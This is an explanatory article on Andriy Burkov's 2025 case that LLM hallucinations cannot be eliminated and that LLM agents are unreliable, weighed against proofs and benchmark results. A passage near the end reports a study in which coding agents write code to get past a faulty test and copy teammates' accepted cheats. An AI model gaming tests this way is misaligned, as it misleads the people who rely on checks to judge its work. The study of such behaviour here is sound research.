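# Andriy Burkov on hallucination and the unreliability of LLM agents

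## Burkov and the debate over AI agents in early 2025

Andriy Burkov is a machine learning engineer and author in Quebec City, best known for *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*. In a series of interviews in 2025, he argued that large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, will always produce some confident falsehoods, called hallucinations. He concluded that agents built on these models will stay too unreliable for serious work without supervision. An agent, as the technology industry had begun to use the word, is an LLM that searches the web, fills in forms, runs code and sends messages on a user's behalf.

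Burkov worked on agents long before they could be built from LLMs. His master's thesis at Université Laval, *Adaptive Dynamics Learning and Q-initialization in the Context of Multiagent Learning* (2007), dealt with programs that learn while other programs around them also learn and act. Each program's best move depends on what the others do, and the others keep changing, so the environment becomes unpredictable. It also grows quickly as agents are added. If one agent can stand in ten positions, two agents have a hundred joint positions and six have a million. Burkov then did a doctorate on multi-agent decision-making. He and his thesis adviser also wrote *Repeated games for multiagent systems* (Burkov and Chaib-Draa, 2013), a survey of the branch of game theory in which the same parties meet repeatedly. The survey gave special attention to artificial agents, whose memory and computing power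 are limited.

His working life has been less theoretical. He joined a Quebec City company of about thirty people that collected job advertisements from the web. A consultancy called CEB bought it, the research firm Gartner bought CEB, and Gartner later sold the business as TalentNeuron. Burkov stayed through each change of owner, as he told Jon Krohn in the Super Data Science Podcast's *LLMs and Agents Are Overhyped, with Dr. Andriy Burkov* (2025). As machine learning lead he ran a team of four, whose models extracted skills, salaries and industries from the advertisements. The models had to recognize, for example, that "excel in Word" refers to Word but not to Excel. By early 2025 the team was using LLMs to write the programs that visit employers' websites and download the postings, and could fully automate this for about half of the sites.

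Burkov criticises a technology that he uses every week and has written a book about. His own publishing company released the book, *The Hundred-Page Language Models Book* (158 pages), in January 2025. Krohn put the readership of Burkov's LinkedIn newsletter at nearly 900,000.

### "Agents won't fly"

On 6 January 2025, nine days before the book appeared, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, set the tone for the year in a keynote at the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas. He declared that the age of agents had arrived and called them a multi-trillion-dollar opportunity (Seipel, 2025). TelecomTV's *Nvidia CEO ushers in the 'agentic AI' era* quotes him describing agents as "the new digital workforce". He expected companies to manage them much like staff, with every company's IT department becoming "the HR department of AI agents" (Fortune, 2025). According to Krohn, Marc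 Benioff, who runs the business software company Salesforce, was just as bullish and predicted that agents would take over the labour force.

Krohn was therefore surprised when Burkov, proposing topics for the interview by email, wrote that AI agents "won't fly". Burkov meant that agents would not work, because a single agent was a rebranded LLM with all of an LLM's faults, and nobody could debug a group of them working together.

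In the episode, which came out on 4 March, Burkov also said that executives like Huang speak as representatives of companies that answer to shareholders, not from the heart. If a statement is legal and raises the share price, he said, they make it. If everyone soon runs agents, everyone will need processors to run them on, and Nvidia sells those processors. Huang unveiled a new generation of them in the same speech. Burkov also recalled that Salesforce had once declared traditional software dead, with a logo that showed the word "software" crossed out, yet traditional software was still around. Later in 2025, on Pondering AI, a podcast hosted by Kimberly Nevala of the software company SAS, he said more bluntly that chief executives and venture capitalists have "no grounds at all" for predicting which professions AI will replace, and he wondered why so few scientists said so in public.

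The commercial interest is plain, but an interested party can still be right. The charge also does not apply to everyone Krohn had cited as a believer in agents, a group that included the researchers Andrew Ng and Andrej Karpathy. Burkov replied that Karpathy chooses his words carefully and describes what might happen without promising that it will. He did not comment on Ng. He also allowed that agents would do some jobs well, such as gathering relevant documents from the web and summarising them for a manager. If the sweeping forecasts are wrong, then, the reasons must be technical, starting with how an LLM produces text.

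### How a language model produces text

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it estimates how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Burkov introduces the idea to Krohn through an older, simpler kind of model that only counts. If "she rides a" precedes "horse" a hundred times and "car" seventy times in a large collection of text, the counting model writes "horse" because that count is higher.

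Counting fails for long passages because almost any sequence of a thousand words is new. An LLM replaces the table of counts with a neural network, trained on trillions of tokens to estimate the probabilities even for passages it has not seen. Software then usually samples the next token, drawing it at random according to those probabilities. If "horse" and "car" were the only candidates and had probabilities in proportion to the counts above, the draw would give "horse" about 59% of the time and "car" about 41%. The software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model estimates again from the longer text. A finished answer takes hundreds or thousands of draws. Developers train the network further on sample conversations and worked problems so that it answers questions instead of merely continuing them, but it still produces text one token at a time.

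That procedure does not check whether a sentence is true. It often produces true statements because the training text made them likely. A hallucination is output that is plausible and stated as fact but is false or unsupported by the source the model was given. For example, chatbots keep describing Burkov as a Ukrainian footballer, though he told Nevala that there is no Ukrainian player of that name. Other answers have claimed that he worked for Google or founded and sold a string of companies, but he said he had done neither. Nevala raised a case of unsupported output, in which a person asks for a summary of a document and gets a mostly accurate one with an extra "fact" that the document does not contain.

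Burkov says that where such errors occur depends on the training data. He compares an LLM with a classifier that sorts pictures of animals by species. If the training set has no pictures of some animal, the classifier will get that animal wrong every time, even if its designers included the name among the possible answers. He says LLMs handle tasks well when they resemble the training data, or are "in distribution", but the output can be wrong in any way when tasks are "out of distribution". For example, a model will do well at extracting place names from a document because it has processed millions of them, but it won't do well at extracting molecules of a kind that the user is the first person on Earth to study.

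That limit would be manageable if users knew where it lay. Mostly they cannot, because the companies that build LLMs keep their training data secret, and even most downloadable models come without it. A business can test a system on its own examples before launch, but the people who built the system think up those examples, and customers will send different ones.

One common remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Before the model answers, a search program finds relevant documents, such as a Wikipedia article on the subject, and adds them to the model's input, so that the model can draw on them as well as on what it retained from training. Burkov recommends the method and thinks it helps a great deal. He told Krohn, as a guess, that a model might hallucinate in 20 or 30 per cent of answers without retrieval and in one or two per cent with it.

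### The textbook agent and the LLM agent

Burkov explains what he thinks is missing from the industry's agents by going back to the standard university textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, defines an agent as anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through actuators. The chapter's main example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares. It perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there, and it can move left, move right, suck or do nothing. The designer needs a performance measure to judge its behavior and must choose that measure carefully. If the machine earns points for the amount of dirt it picks up, it can score highly by dumping the dirt back on the floor and cleaning it up again. It is better to award a point for each clean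 square at each moment. A *rational* agent picks the action that can be expected to score best, given everything it has perceived and whatever knowledge it started with.

Burkov's summary for Nevala runs the two definitions together. An agent acts in an environment, knows which actions are open to it, receives feedback, and uses the feedback to choose the next best action, because somebody has optimised it for a goal in that environment. His thesis shows what "optimised" means to someone with his training. In Q-learning, a method that the thesis builds on, the agent keeps a running estimate Q(s, a) of how much reward it can expect in the long run if it takes action a in situation s. After each action it corrects the estimate:

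Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [R(s, a) + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

R(s, a) is the reward for the action just taken, s′ is the resulting situation, and the last term is the value of the best action a′ available from there. The number γ sets how much future rewards count relative to present ones, and α sets how far a single experience moves the estimate. For example, a vacuum cleaner might start with an estimate of zero for sucking on a dirty square, get one point for leaving the square clean, and predict no further reward. If α is one half, the estimate rises to 0.5 after the first try and 0.75 after the second. With enough tries in every situation and an α that gradually shrinks towards zero, the estimates settle on the correct values, and the agent can take the highest-rated action.

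In Burkov's view, most of the products that companies sold as agents in 2025 were not agents. The developer "proclaimed" an off-the-shelf LLM an agent by writing in the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, that it was now a helpful agent with a search engine and a calculator. If asked, the model will restate its goal in new words, which impresses people, but LLMs are built to restate text, so this is little evidence that it will reach the goal.

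The mechanism that lets such a model act is simple. Suppose a user wants a hotel room in Quebec City for the night of 4 March. The model's input contains the request and a description of the functions it may call, including one that looks up free rooms by city and date. The model generates tokens as always, and these spell out the name of that function with Quebec City and 4 March as its inputs. An ordinary program recognises the pattern, queries the hotel's database and appends the reply, a list of rooms and prices, to the model's input. The model then generates again from the longer text, and may write a call to the booking function or a question for the user. The cycle repeats until the model writes a final answer. If the model had written 4 May at the first step, the program would have looked up that date, and every later step would have built on the wrong list.

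By the textbook's first definition, this is clearly an agent. Russell and Norvig expressly include software that takes in file contents and network packets and responds by writing files and sending packets. Burkov denies that anyone has optimised it for the place where it will work, but even that distinction has become less clear. In the same conversation with Krohn, he praised the Chinese company DeepSeek for training its R1 model on automatically checked problems in mathematics, logic and programming, with a reward of one for a correct solution and zero for a wrong one. That is optimisation by feedback in the full textbook sense. However, the training used exercises, not the salary records, outdated documents and old software of a company's internal network, where Burkov expects agents to "break their teeth".

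Others in his old field share the complaint about vocabulary. In *Large Language Models Miss the Multi-Agent Mark*, La Malfa, La Malfa and colleagues accuse builders of multi-agent LLM systems of misappropriating the field's terminology, partly because the "cooperation" between their agents is often scripted.

### The argument in steps

Burkov has not set out his case as a formal argument. Put in order, what he told Krohn and Nevala comes to this:

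1. LLMs make errors at a rate that better training and retrieval can lower but cannot bring to zero.
2. A model has no dependable way to detect its own errors, so it states false answers as confidently as true ones.
3. Users cannot tell in advance where the errors will fall, because they cannot see the training data and so do not know which tasks resemble it.
4. An agent acts on its errors and passes them on, to its own later steps, to other software or to other agents.
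5. Agents built on LLMs are therefore unfit for serious work that nobody supervises.

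## Burkov's 2025 case that hallucination cannot be removed

Burkov argues that hallucination follows from how LLMs learn and generate text, so developers can reduce it but never eliminate it. Computer scientists have tried to prove much the same thing, but their results only partly support him.

### The causes Burkov gives

Burkov most often attributes hallucination to missing training data. In Pondering AI's *LLMs Are Useful Liars with Andriy Burkov*, he said he had used an LLM to build an application for translators in one weekend, with user accounts and billing. Public code collections contain many similar applications. But he would bet against an LLM writing a good driver for unusual hardware, because programmers rarely put such low-level code online. Gaps in training data also matter when the user gives an LLM a document to summarize. The LLM first converts the words into numbers using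 parameters, which are values set during training. If the document's vocabulary was rare in the training data, the parameters that handle it are poorly trained, and the summary can go wrong unpredictably.

Burkov also attributes hallucination to the random draw that picks each token. Suppose an LLM is summarising an article about potatoes, and the next word is about equally likely to be "tomato", which suits the sentence so far, or "potato", which suits the article. If the draw picks "tomato", every later token depends on that word, and the summary continues about tomatoes.

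Some evidence supports the second half of that account. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) had models answer a question with references and then answer two follow-up questions. Between 3 and 20% of the incorrect references in a first answer reappeared later in the conversation. The draw seems to matter less, since hallucination rates stayed largely stable when the researchers varied the temperature, which controls how random the draw is.

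His other explanation is that LLMs "don't know what they don't know". On the Super Data Science Podcast he described asking o3-mini whether his new book was good. o3-mini is an OpenAI reasoning model, an LLM trained to write out intermediate steps before its final answer. The book had just come out, and he was sure that the model's training data ended before then. The model wrote in its intermediate steps that this was probably a new book, that it had little information about it, and that Burkov had a great reputation. Its final answer was that experts and readers praised the book, with no hint that this was speculation. Burkov doubts that a certainty score would help. He told Nevala that neural networks that sort things into classes usually output a certainty of 90% or more, whether they are right or wrong.

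That claim is too strong. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) reprints measurements of OpenAI's GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions. Before the final stage of training, the model was well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 70% probability, for example, were right about 70% of the time. That final stage made the model a better assistant but worsened its calibration.

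Fan and colleagues found another sign that models have some information about their own limits. They asked models 350 short questions about artworks and research papers, some invented and some real but obscure. Models were more likely to decline to answer when the item was invented. The researchers suggest that the training data contains no trace of an invented title but just enough about an obscure one to make a guess worthwhile. Burkov's new book is much like the obscure titles, because people had discussed his earlier book all over the web.

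### Reasoning, refusals and retrieval

Burkov agrees that reasoning models are better. He describes the intermediate steps as a buffer in which the model can collect facts and try out several phrasings. The final answer then depends on all of that text, so a single stray "tomato" no longer outweighs many mentions of potatoes. Kalai and colleagues, for example, asked DeepSeek's V3 model ten times how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and it answered two or three each time. DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spells the word out letter by letter and arrives at one.

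But reasoning models also "double down on lies", Burkov told Nevala. He said that when a user objected to a false answer, older models would apologise and offer another, which might also be false, whereas newer ones produce more falsehoods to support the first. Measurements of whether reasoning reduces hallucination are mixed. On legal questions, Fan and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 hallucinated in 46.4% of its claims with reasoning switched off and 25.7% at the highest setting, although it did worse at the medium setting than at the low one. The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 stayed at about 45% however much it reasoned. More reasoning tends to produce longer answers, which contain more claims that could be wrong.

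Developers can also train a model to say that it doesn't know. Burkov thinks some Chinese developers did this by pairing the names of famous people with answers, and obscure or invented names with refusals. One such model told him that it had never heard of Andriy Burkov, but correctly named him when he asked who wrote *The Hundred-Page Machine Learning Book*. He calls this training method a hack because the model learns to refuse certain kinds of names rather than to recognise where it is likely to be wrong. Krohn had noticed the opposite fault in Anthropic's Claude, which kept warning him that a topic was niche when he thought it wasn't.

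Burkov rates retrieval-augmented generation as the best remedy. He roughly guesses that it cuts hallucination from 20 or 30% to 1 or 2%, but he thinks it can leave more questions unanswered. A model told to answer only from a company's documents may be unable to answer questions they don't cover, even where its training would have supplied a good answer. He said it might answer half of the questions, while an unrestricted model would answer all of them less accurately.

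He presents this as an example of the trade-off between precision, the share of the given answers that are right, and recall, the share of all the questions that get a right answer. A model might face 100 questions, 60 that it gets right 99% of the time and 40 that it gets right half the time. If it answers all of them, it gets about 79 right and 21 wrong. If it answers only the 60, it gets about 59 right and at most one wrong, but leaves 40 unanswered. Burkov told Nevala that "you cannot have both", and suggested showing users two answers, one from the documents and one from the model's training. He is right about any one model, but a better model can improve both precision and recall, as the 2026 test results below show.

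### Facts that appear once

Kalai and colleagues, three of whom worked at OpenAI, proved that some hallucination is unavoidable in a particular kind of model. In their proof, they compared generating statements with the simpler task of judging whether a statement is valid.

Every plausible statement belongs either to a valid set V or to a set of errors E. The training text is assumed, generously, to contain only valid statements. In the judging task, half of the examples come from the training text and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can be used as a judge by counting a statement as valid if the model would generate it with a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors.

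This judge can go wrong in two ways. It may accept a false statement, in which case the model gives that statement a noticeable probability and will sometimes write it. Or it may reject a true one, because the model gives it too little probability. The missing probability must go somewhere, and since there are usually far more falsehoods than truths, most of it goes to falsehoods. Both kinds of misjudgment therefore add to the errors the model generates:

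error rate ≥ 2 × (misjudgment rate) − |V|/|E| − δ

The last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is. It compares the total probability of the statements the judge accepts under the model with their total probability in the training text. Ordinary training on text pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could fit the text better just by rescaling its probabilities. A base model is one that has had only this training and has not yet been turned into an assistant. When δ is small, a base model will produce errors wherever true and false statements are hard to tell apart.

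Birthdays are the clearest case, since no pattern connects a person's name to a date. Suppose 20% of the birthday statements in the training text concern people whose birthday appears there only once. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen once in a sample is a good estimate of the chance that the next item will be new. If people ask about birthdays in the same proportions as the text mentions them, about 20% of their questions will concern someone whose birthday the model never saw. A base model imitates its training text, where people state birthdays with confidence, so it gives a date anyway, and that date is wrong 364 times out of 365.

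The exact bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, subtracts some small corrections. If s is the share of facts seen once and N the number of training examples, then

error rate ≥ s − 2/364 − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

If s is 20% and there are a billion examples, the two middle terms are each about half a percentage point, so a perfectly calibrated base model would give a wrong birthday at least 19% of the time.

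This result supports Burkov's claim about gaps in the data and makes it more exact, but it gives less support to his story about tomatoes. Kalai and colleagues point out that people also produce words one at a time. In their proof, the errors come from fitting a model to the training text, regardless of how the model generates its text.

The birthday result covers only facts that nobody could work out from other facts. *Innovation* (2026) explains that in an earlier version of the theory, Kalai and Santosh Vempala defined a fact as any statement that the source documents could contain. By that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia hallucinates whenever it writes something absent from Wikipedia, so a correct new proof would be a hallucination.

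### The way out, and its price

A model can avoid the bound by abstaining. Kalai and colleagues imagine a system that has a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else. It never hallucinates, but it is badly calibrated in their sense because it no longer imitates the training text. δ is therefore large, and the bound no longer implies that the system must make errors. This is why they say hallucinations are "inevitable only for base models". The products people use have all had further training. Burkov himself has built something similar to the imagined system, a chatbot that fills fixed templates with figures from his company's database.

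In the birthday example, a model that abstained exactly when it should would leave a fifth of the questions unanswered. A real model has only an imperfect signal of what it has learned, so it would also have to abstain on some questions it could have answered correctly.

Developers have had little reason to accept that trade-off. Most tests of LLMs give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know", so a guess can only help. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting uncertainty. Developers compete on these tests, so they end up favouring models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 90%, the penalty is nine points. A model that is 80% sure would then expect 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 =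 −1 point from answering, so it should abstain.

That would remove a bad incentive, which is a separate issue from Burkov's complaint that models lack the necessary self-knowledge. But if test scoring is part of the cause, the confident errors he saw in 2025 came partly from what developers chose to reward, and they could reward something else. Retrieval does not remove the incentive, because the usual scoring still rewards guessing when a search finds nothing useful.

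### A proof about every possible question

Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, reached a broader conclusion with a different argument. They treat both an LLM and the truth as computable functions, meaning functions that a program can carry out, and say the LLM hallucinates wherever the two differ. They argue that because no LLM can learn every computable function, any LLM used as a general problem solver will hallucinate.

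Proofs of this type rely on a diagonal argument. In simplified form, the models and questions are numbered, and the "truth" is defined to differ from the first model's answer to the first question, the second model's answer to the second question, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong at least once. Retraining doesn't help, because the retrained model is also on the list. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, concludes that LLMs cannot eliminate their own hallucinations, for example by reasoning step by step, and need outside help such as retrieval or human intervention.

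The argument depends on a truth constructed to defeat the models, so it does not show that they fail on any question a person would ask, or how often they fail. A model could answer every question shorter than a million words correctly and still fail on infinitely many longer ones, and no user would notice. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) make this objection in their reply, *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. The argument also applies to any program that has to answer every possible question, including an LLM joined to a search engine, so it identifies no special weakness of LLMs. It also treats "I don't know" as a disagreement with the truth, whereas Kalai and colleagues count it as a valid response. "I don't know" is the response one would want if one asked a model to decrypt a message without the key.

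Burkov can therefore cite Xu and colleagues for the claim that the hallucination rate will never be exactly zero over all possible questions. But his conclusion about agents also depends on the actual rates, because a business could tolerate one error in a billion answers.

### Measured rates

The HalluHard test has 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. A second LLM plays the user and generates two follow-up questions. The tested models must cite a source for every factual claim, and an automated judge searches for the source, reads the full text where it can, and checks whether the source exists and supports the claim. For programming, the judge looks for invented software packages and functions and marks down the whole response if it finds one. To save money, Fan and colleagues used 100 of the opening questions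 in each of the three other fields and checked up to five claims per response.

The percentages below are hallucination rates for the two models that they tested both with and without web search.

| Model | Web search | Legal | Research | Medical | Programming | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | off | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 | 60.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | on | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 | 30.2 |
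| GPT-5.2, reasoning | off | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 | 53.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | on | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 | 38.2 |

Burkov's guess implies that retrieval cuts hallucination at least tenfold. Here search halved the average rate for one model and cut it by less than a third for the other, and in two places the rate rose slightly. On the research questions, search reduced the share of Opus 4.5's claims that cited a wrong or non-existent source from 38.6% to 7.0%, but 29.5% of the model's claims still had content that the source did not support. In one example from the paper, a model cited a real set of test questions and wrote that it covered time-sensitive knowledge, when its creators had required answers that do not change over time.

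The questions are deliberately hard, so the rates don't show how often everyday answers are false. A claim may also be true even if the cited source doesn't support it. Some failures occurred because the models could not open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. The judge is built on an LLM, and agreed with human reviewers on 88% of its decisions about content. Fan and colleagues note that OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of around 1% without search on an older test with well-documented topics. GPT-5's rate on HalluHard was 71.8%. Burkov's 1 or 2% may be fair for easy questions, but a model's rate varies too much with the questions for a single figure to describe it.

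The models in the table date from late 2025, and newer ones do better on other tests. OpenAI's own figures for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, are very low but hard to interpret. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics* (2026), the launch announcement first gave a hallucination rate of 4.2%, then 2% a few hours later. The same revision lowered the reported rate for the preceding model, GPT-5.6 Sol, from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers would be its best estimate of the available models' performance.

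Independent results come from Artificial Analysis (2025), a benchmarking firm that wrote 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics to test what models retain from training. It defines hallucination rate unusually, as the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model failed to answer correctly, including those on which it abstained or answered only in part. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, reported that xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 both answered 39% of the questions correctly, but had hallucination rates of 64% and 81% respectively. GPT-5 therefore guessed more often, giving wrong answers to about 49 of every 100 questions, compared with about 39 for Grok 4.

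By October 2026 the best models had improved a great deal on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test, even though the firm had removed questions that had become too easy. On v1.1, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. The test's net score subtracts wrong answers from right ones and does not penalise abstention. The leading models scored barely above zero in 2025. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon now leads with 54, and its hallucination rate is 11%. Those figures imply roughly 59 right answers and 5 wrong ones per 100 questions, with the rest unanswered or answered only in part. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 has the most right answers, 68, but its net score of 46 implies about 22 wrong ones. On these numbers, Fable is a better choice than Carbon only if a wrong answer does the user less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

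## Burkov's 2025 case against agents and the advice for deployment

Burkov's case against agents starts from the fact that, unlike chatbots, they act on their own output. A chatbot's false answer does no harm until somebody relies on it, but an agent can make a false statement about a spare part and order the wrong one before anyone has read the statement.

### The tractor part

On Pondering AI, Burkov imagined a company that needs a replacement tractor part. A different supplier makes the part from a similar but not identical material and describes it in different words. If the company tells an agent to find the best part, he said, the agent is almost guaranteed to buy one for a BMW or a Mercedes, because the web probably has little detail about what is inside a tractor.

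He expects other tasks to go better. An agent can search for news on a topic once a day and condense it into bullet points, since its training data was full of articles, web pages and bullet points. It may also manage a hotel booking, because programmers have published a lot of code for reservation systems. All these tasks use the same loop of generating text and calling functions, but in his account they differ in how much similar material was in the training data.

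Burkov did not report trying the tractor errand, and his 99.99999% odds are a figure of speech. An agent given the manufacturer's parts catalogue would not have to depend on its training. But the harder part of the job is deciding whether a slightly different material will do, and the catalogue may not be enough to settle that.

A human buyer would probably notice that BMW does not make tractors. Burkov thinks an agent lacks this safeguard because a system prompt does not give it a goal. He told Krohn that an LLM's apparent purpose comes from whoever wrote its instructions. In his view, the model only reacts to text and cannot plan, and it sometimes departs from its instructions for reasons nobody can find. A bad purchase also leaves an off-the-shelf LLM's parameters unchanged for the next order, whereas in Q-learning the wrong part would bring a low reward and reduce the estimated value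 of that action.

This shows less than Burkov suggests, since a lift reaches the right floor without having a purpose of its own. The important thing is how often the model follows its instructions, and a company can measure that. Developers can also train a model for the job. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) predicted that groups of agents coordinated by elaborate prompts were unlikely to last.

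Burkov's point about private software is stronger. A company's payroll system, code and internal documents are mostly absent from public training data, so the agent has to work with material it mostly wasn't trained on. Retrieving the documents helps only if they are correct, and Burkov expects some to be out of date. A search program may be as likely to return an old instruction as the current one.

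Burkov says the user gives the agent a task, waits, and gets a result some time later, with no one watching it work. He says developers have no way to detect a wrong output along the way. When customers complain, the developers cannot tell whether a few more training examples would fix the fault or whether the task is so unfamiliar that no number of examples would. He advised executives to think "maybe 30 times" before putting anything based on an LLM in front of customers.

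### Groups of agents

Burkov objects to multi-agent systems mainly because they are hard to debug. To find a fault in ordinary software, a programmer pauses the program at a breakpoint, then runs it one operation at a time and watches the values change. On the Super Data Science Podcast, Burkov asked Krohn to imagine doing this to one agent while 25 others, all separate programs, keep running. This is difficult even with human-written software, and it is harder with an LLM, which has no readable lines of code to step through.

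Burkov said that for a multi-agent system to work, its designers need complete control over every agent. They could then fix a schedule and a format for messages, and an abnormal message would stand out. He thinks this is impossible with LLMs because nobody controls how they reach decisions.

Errors can also travel. One agent's output is another's input, so the second may treat the first one's false statement as a fact. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, planted a single false claim in groups of LLM agents and counted how many repeated it or relied on it. They describe the spread with two numbers: β, the chance that a false claim in one agent's output leads a given reader to adopt it in the next round, and δ, the rate at which agents drop a claim they have adopted. An agent that reads k others, all of which have adopted the claim, will adopt it in the next round with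 probability

1 − (1 − β)^k

In groups where agents exchanged messages without a coordinator, β was about 0.37. One mistaken colleague therefore has a 37% chance of passing the claim on, and three together have a 75% chance. In groups that passed work along a chain, β was 0.92. The estimates of δ never exceeded 0.025, so agents hardly ever recovered. By the end, 82% to 100% of agents had adopted the claim, depending on how the group was arranged.

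These results support Burkov's worry about what happens once an error is circulating. They don't show how often agents produce such errors unprompted, or how often the errors make the task fail. A software layer that tracked and checked the claims in messages stopped the final spread in at least 89% of runs.

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, compared the overall performance of single agents and four kinds of team, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested 260 combinations of model, team and task, keeping the tools, instructions and computing budget the same. The table gives average scores in per cent for the single agents and for whichever kind of team did best.

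| Task | Single agent | Best kind of team |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9 | 63.1 |
| Web research | 31.8 | 34.7 |
| Office work | 62.9 | 66.4 |
| Software repair | 52.2 | 51.1 |
| Command-line work | 34.4 | 35.0 |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8 | 34.6 |

Teams did well in finance because agents could study regulatory news, company filings and operations separately before a coordinator combined the findings. The steps in the Minecraft tasks have to be done in order. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted it. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used up its budget on messages. The worst-performing type of team scored 17.0 on the Minecraft tasks, 70% below the single agent.

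*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* also reports an "error amplification" of 17.2 for teams whose agents work separately and 4.4 for teams with a coordinator. These numbers estimate the extra computation that coordination failures cause, so they support Burkov less than they appear to. The teams failed only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as a single agent. Once Kim and colleagues accounted for other features of the teams, such as efficiency, error amplification did not significantly predict success. Overhead seems to have hurt their teams more than mistakes spreading between agents did.

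Bad conduct, like false statements, can spread among agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems with one faulty test, which correct code could not pass, and told them not to write code just to get past it. Only 7% of agents did so when working alone. When a shared record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% when the record held only honest work. This is rule-breaking rather than hallucination, and it varied by model. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat.

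One of Vaid's results matters for any system that relies on checking. An AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but the reviewed cheats, nearly all marked as rejected, stayed where other agents could copy them. After a reviewed cheat appeared in their record, 59 of 172 agents cheated.

Vaid's experiments also count against the claim that nobody can debug such systems. In teams, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced the increase over the 7% to one line in the instructions for teams, which told agents that their code would be accepted if it passed the tests they could see. Single agents given that line cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team agents without it cheated in 4 of 68. So an experimenter can find a cause by changing one input at a time and repeating the run, without seeing inside the model. That takes many runs, and a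 company cannot repeat a run that has already sent emails or paid a supplier.

### Errors that multiply

Burkov used his team's system for writing programs that collect job advertisements to illustrate how errors build up. The system might have to make five, ten or fifteen decisions, such as which link leads to the careers page, whether it has reached the right page, and which piece of text is the job title. If an LLM gets 15% wrong at each decision, he said, the chance of reaching the correct result falls towards zero very fast.

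If every decision has to be right and the errors are independent, the chance that a run of n steps succeeds is 0.85^n. That gives 44% for five steps, 20% for ten and 9% for fifteen.

Now add a check after each step. Suppose it catches 90% of errors, never rejects correct work, and sends rejected work back for another try. On each try, the agent is right 85% of the time and the check passes the work. It is wrong and caught 13.5% of the time, and wrong but missed 1.5% of the time. Only the first and last of these outcomes end the step, so the share of finished steps that are wrong is

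0.015 / (0.85 + 0.015) ≈ 1.7%

With this imperfect check, all ten steps succeed about 84% of the time (0.983^10) instead of usually failing, and the system needs only about 16% more attempts.

Calculations like this need strong assumptions. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) lists the main ones in its own theorem about error across agents: errors are independent, one surviving error spoils the result, and the checker catches a constant share of errors. Real agents can break these assumptions, which can make the actual failure rate higher or lower than the calculated one.

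Errors may cluster in certain jobs. If an agent gets every step right in the 85% of jobs that resemble its training data and every step wrong in the rest, its error rate per step is 15%, but it still completes 85% of ten-step jobs without any checks. An agent may also notice and fix an early mistake, so one error does not always make the job fail.

Retries can fail in the same way each time. If the 15% of steps that go wrong are ones the model never gets right, like the tractor part Burkov describes, each new attempt is another wrong answer with a one-in-ten chance of passing the check. With unlimited retries, one eventually passes, and the error rate returns to 15%. It would be better to call a person after the first rejection. That keeps missed errors at 1.5% of steps, but it interrupts somebody an average of about 1.35 times per ten-step job.

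The check may also be worse than assumed. If it is another copy of the same LLM, it may overlook the errors the first copy tends to make. A check that catches only half the errors raises the error per step to about 8% and cuts ten-step success to about 43%. The faulty test in Vaid's experiments broke a different assumption because it rejected all correct work, so an agent that had to retry until the test passed could pass only by cheating.

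### How Burkov would deploy an LLM

Burkov's first plan for his four-person team was to stop training models and simply write instructions for LLMs. The team concluded that this helps only at the beginning of a project. What he told Krohn and Nevala amounts to the following procedure:

1. Build a prototype with an instructed LLM at every point that needs a decision. Training fifteen separate models first would have taken his team years.
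2. Measure each component on real data that played no part in its training, not on invented test cases.
3. Replace the weakest component with a model trained for that one decision, which can be a fine-tuned LLM or something much smaller. Continue until accuracy is high enough for the job, which may mean 95 or 99%.
4. Have an expert in the subject review the output.
5. Verify every claim on which something critical depends.

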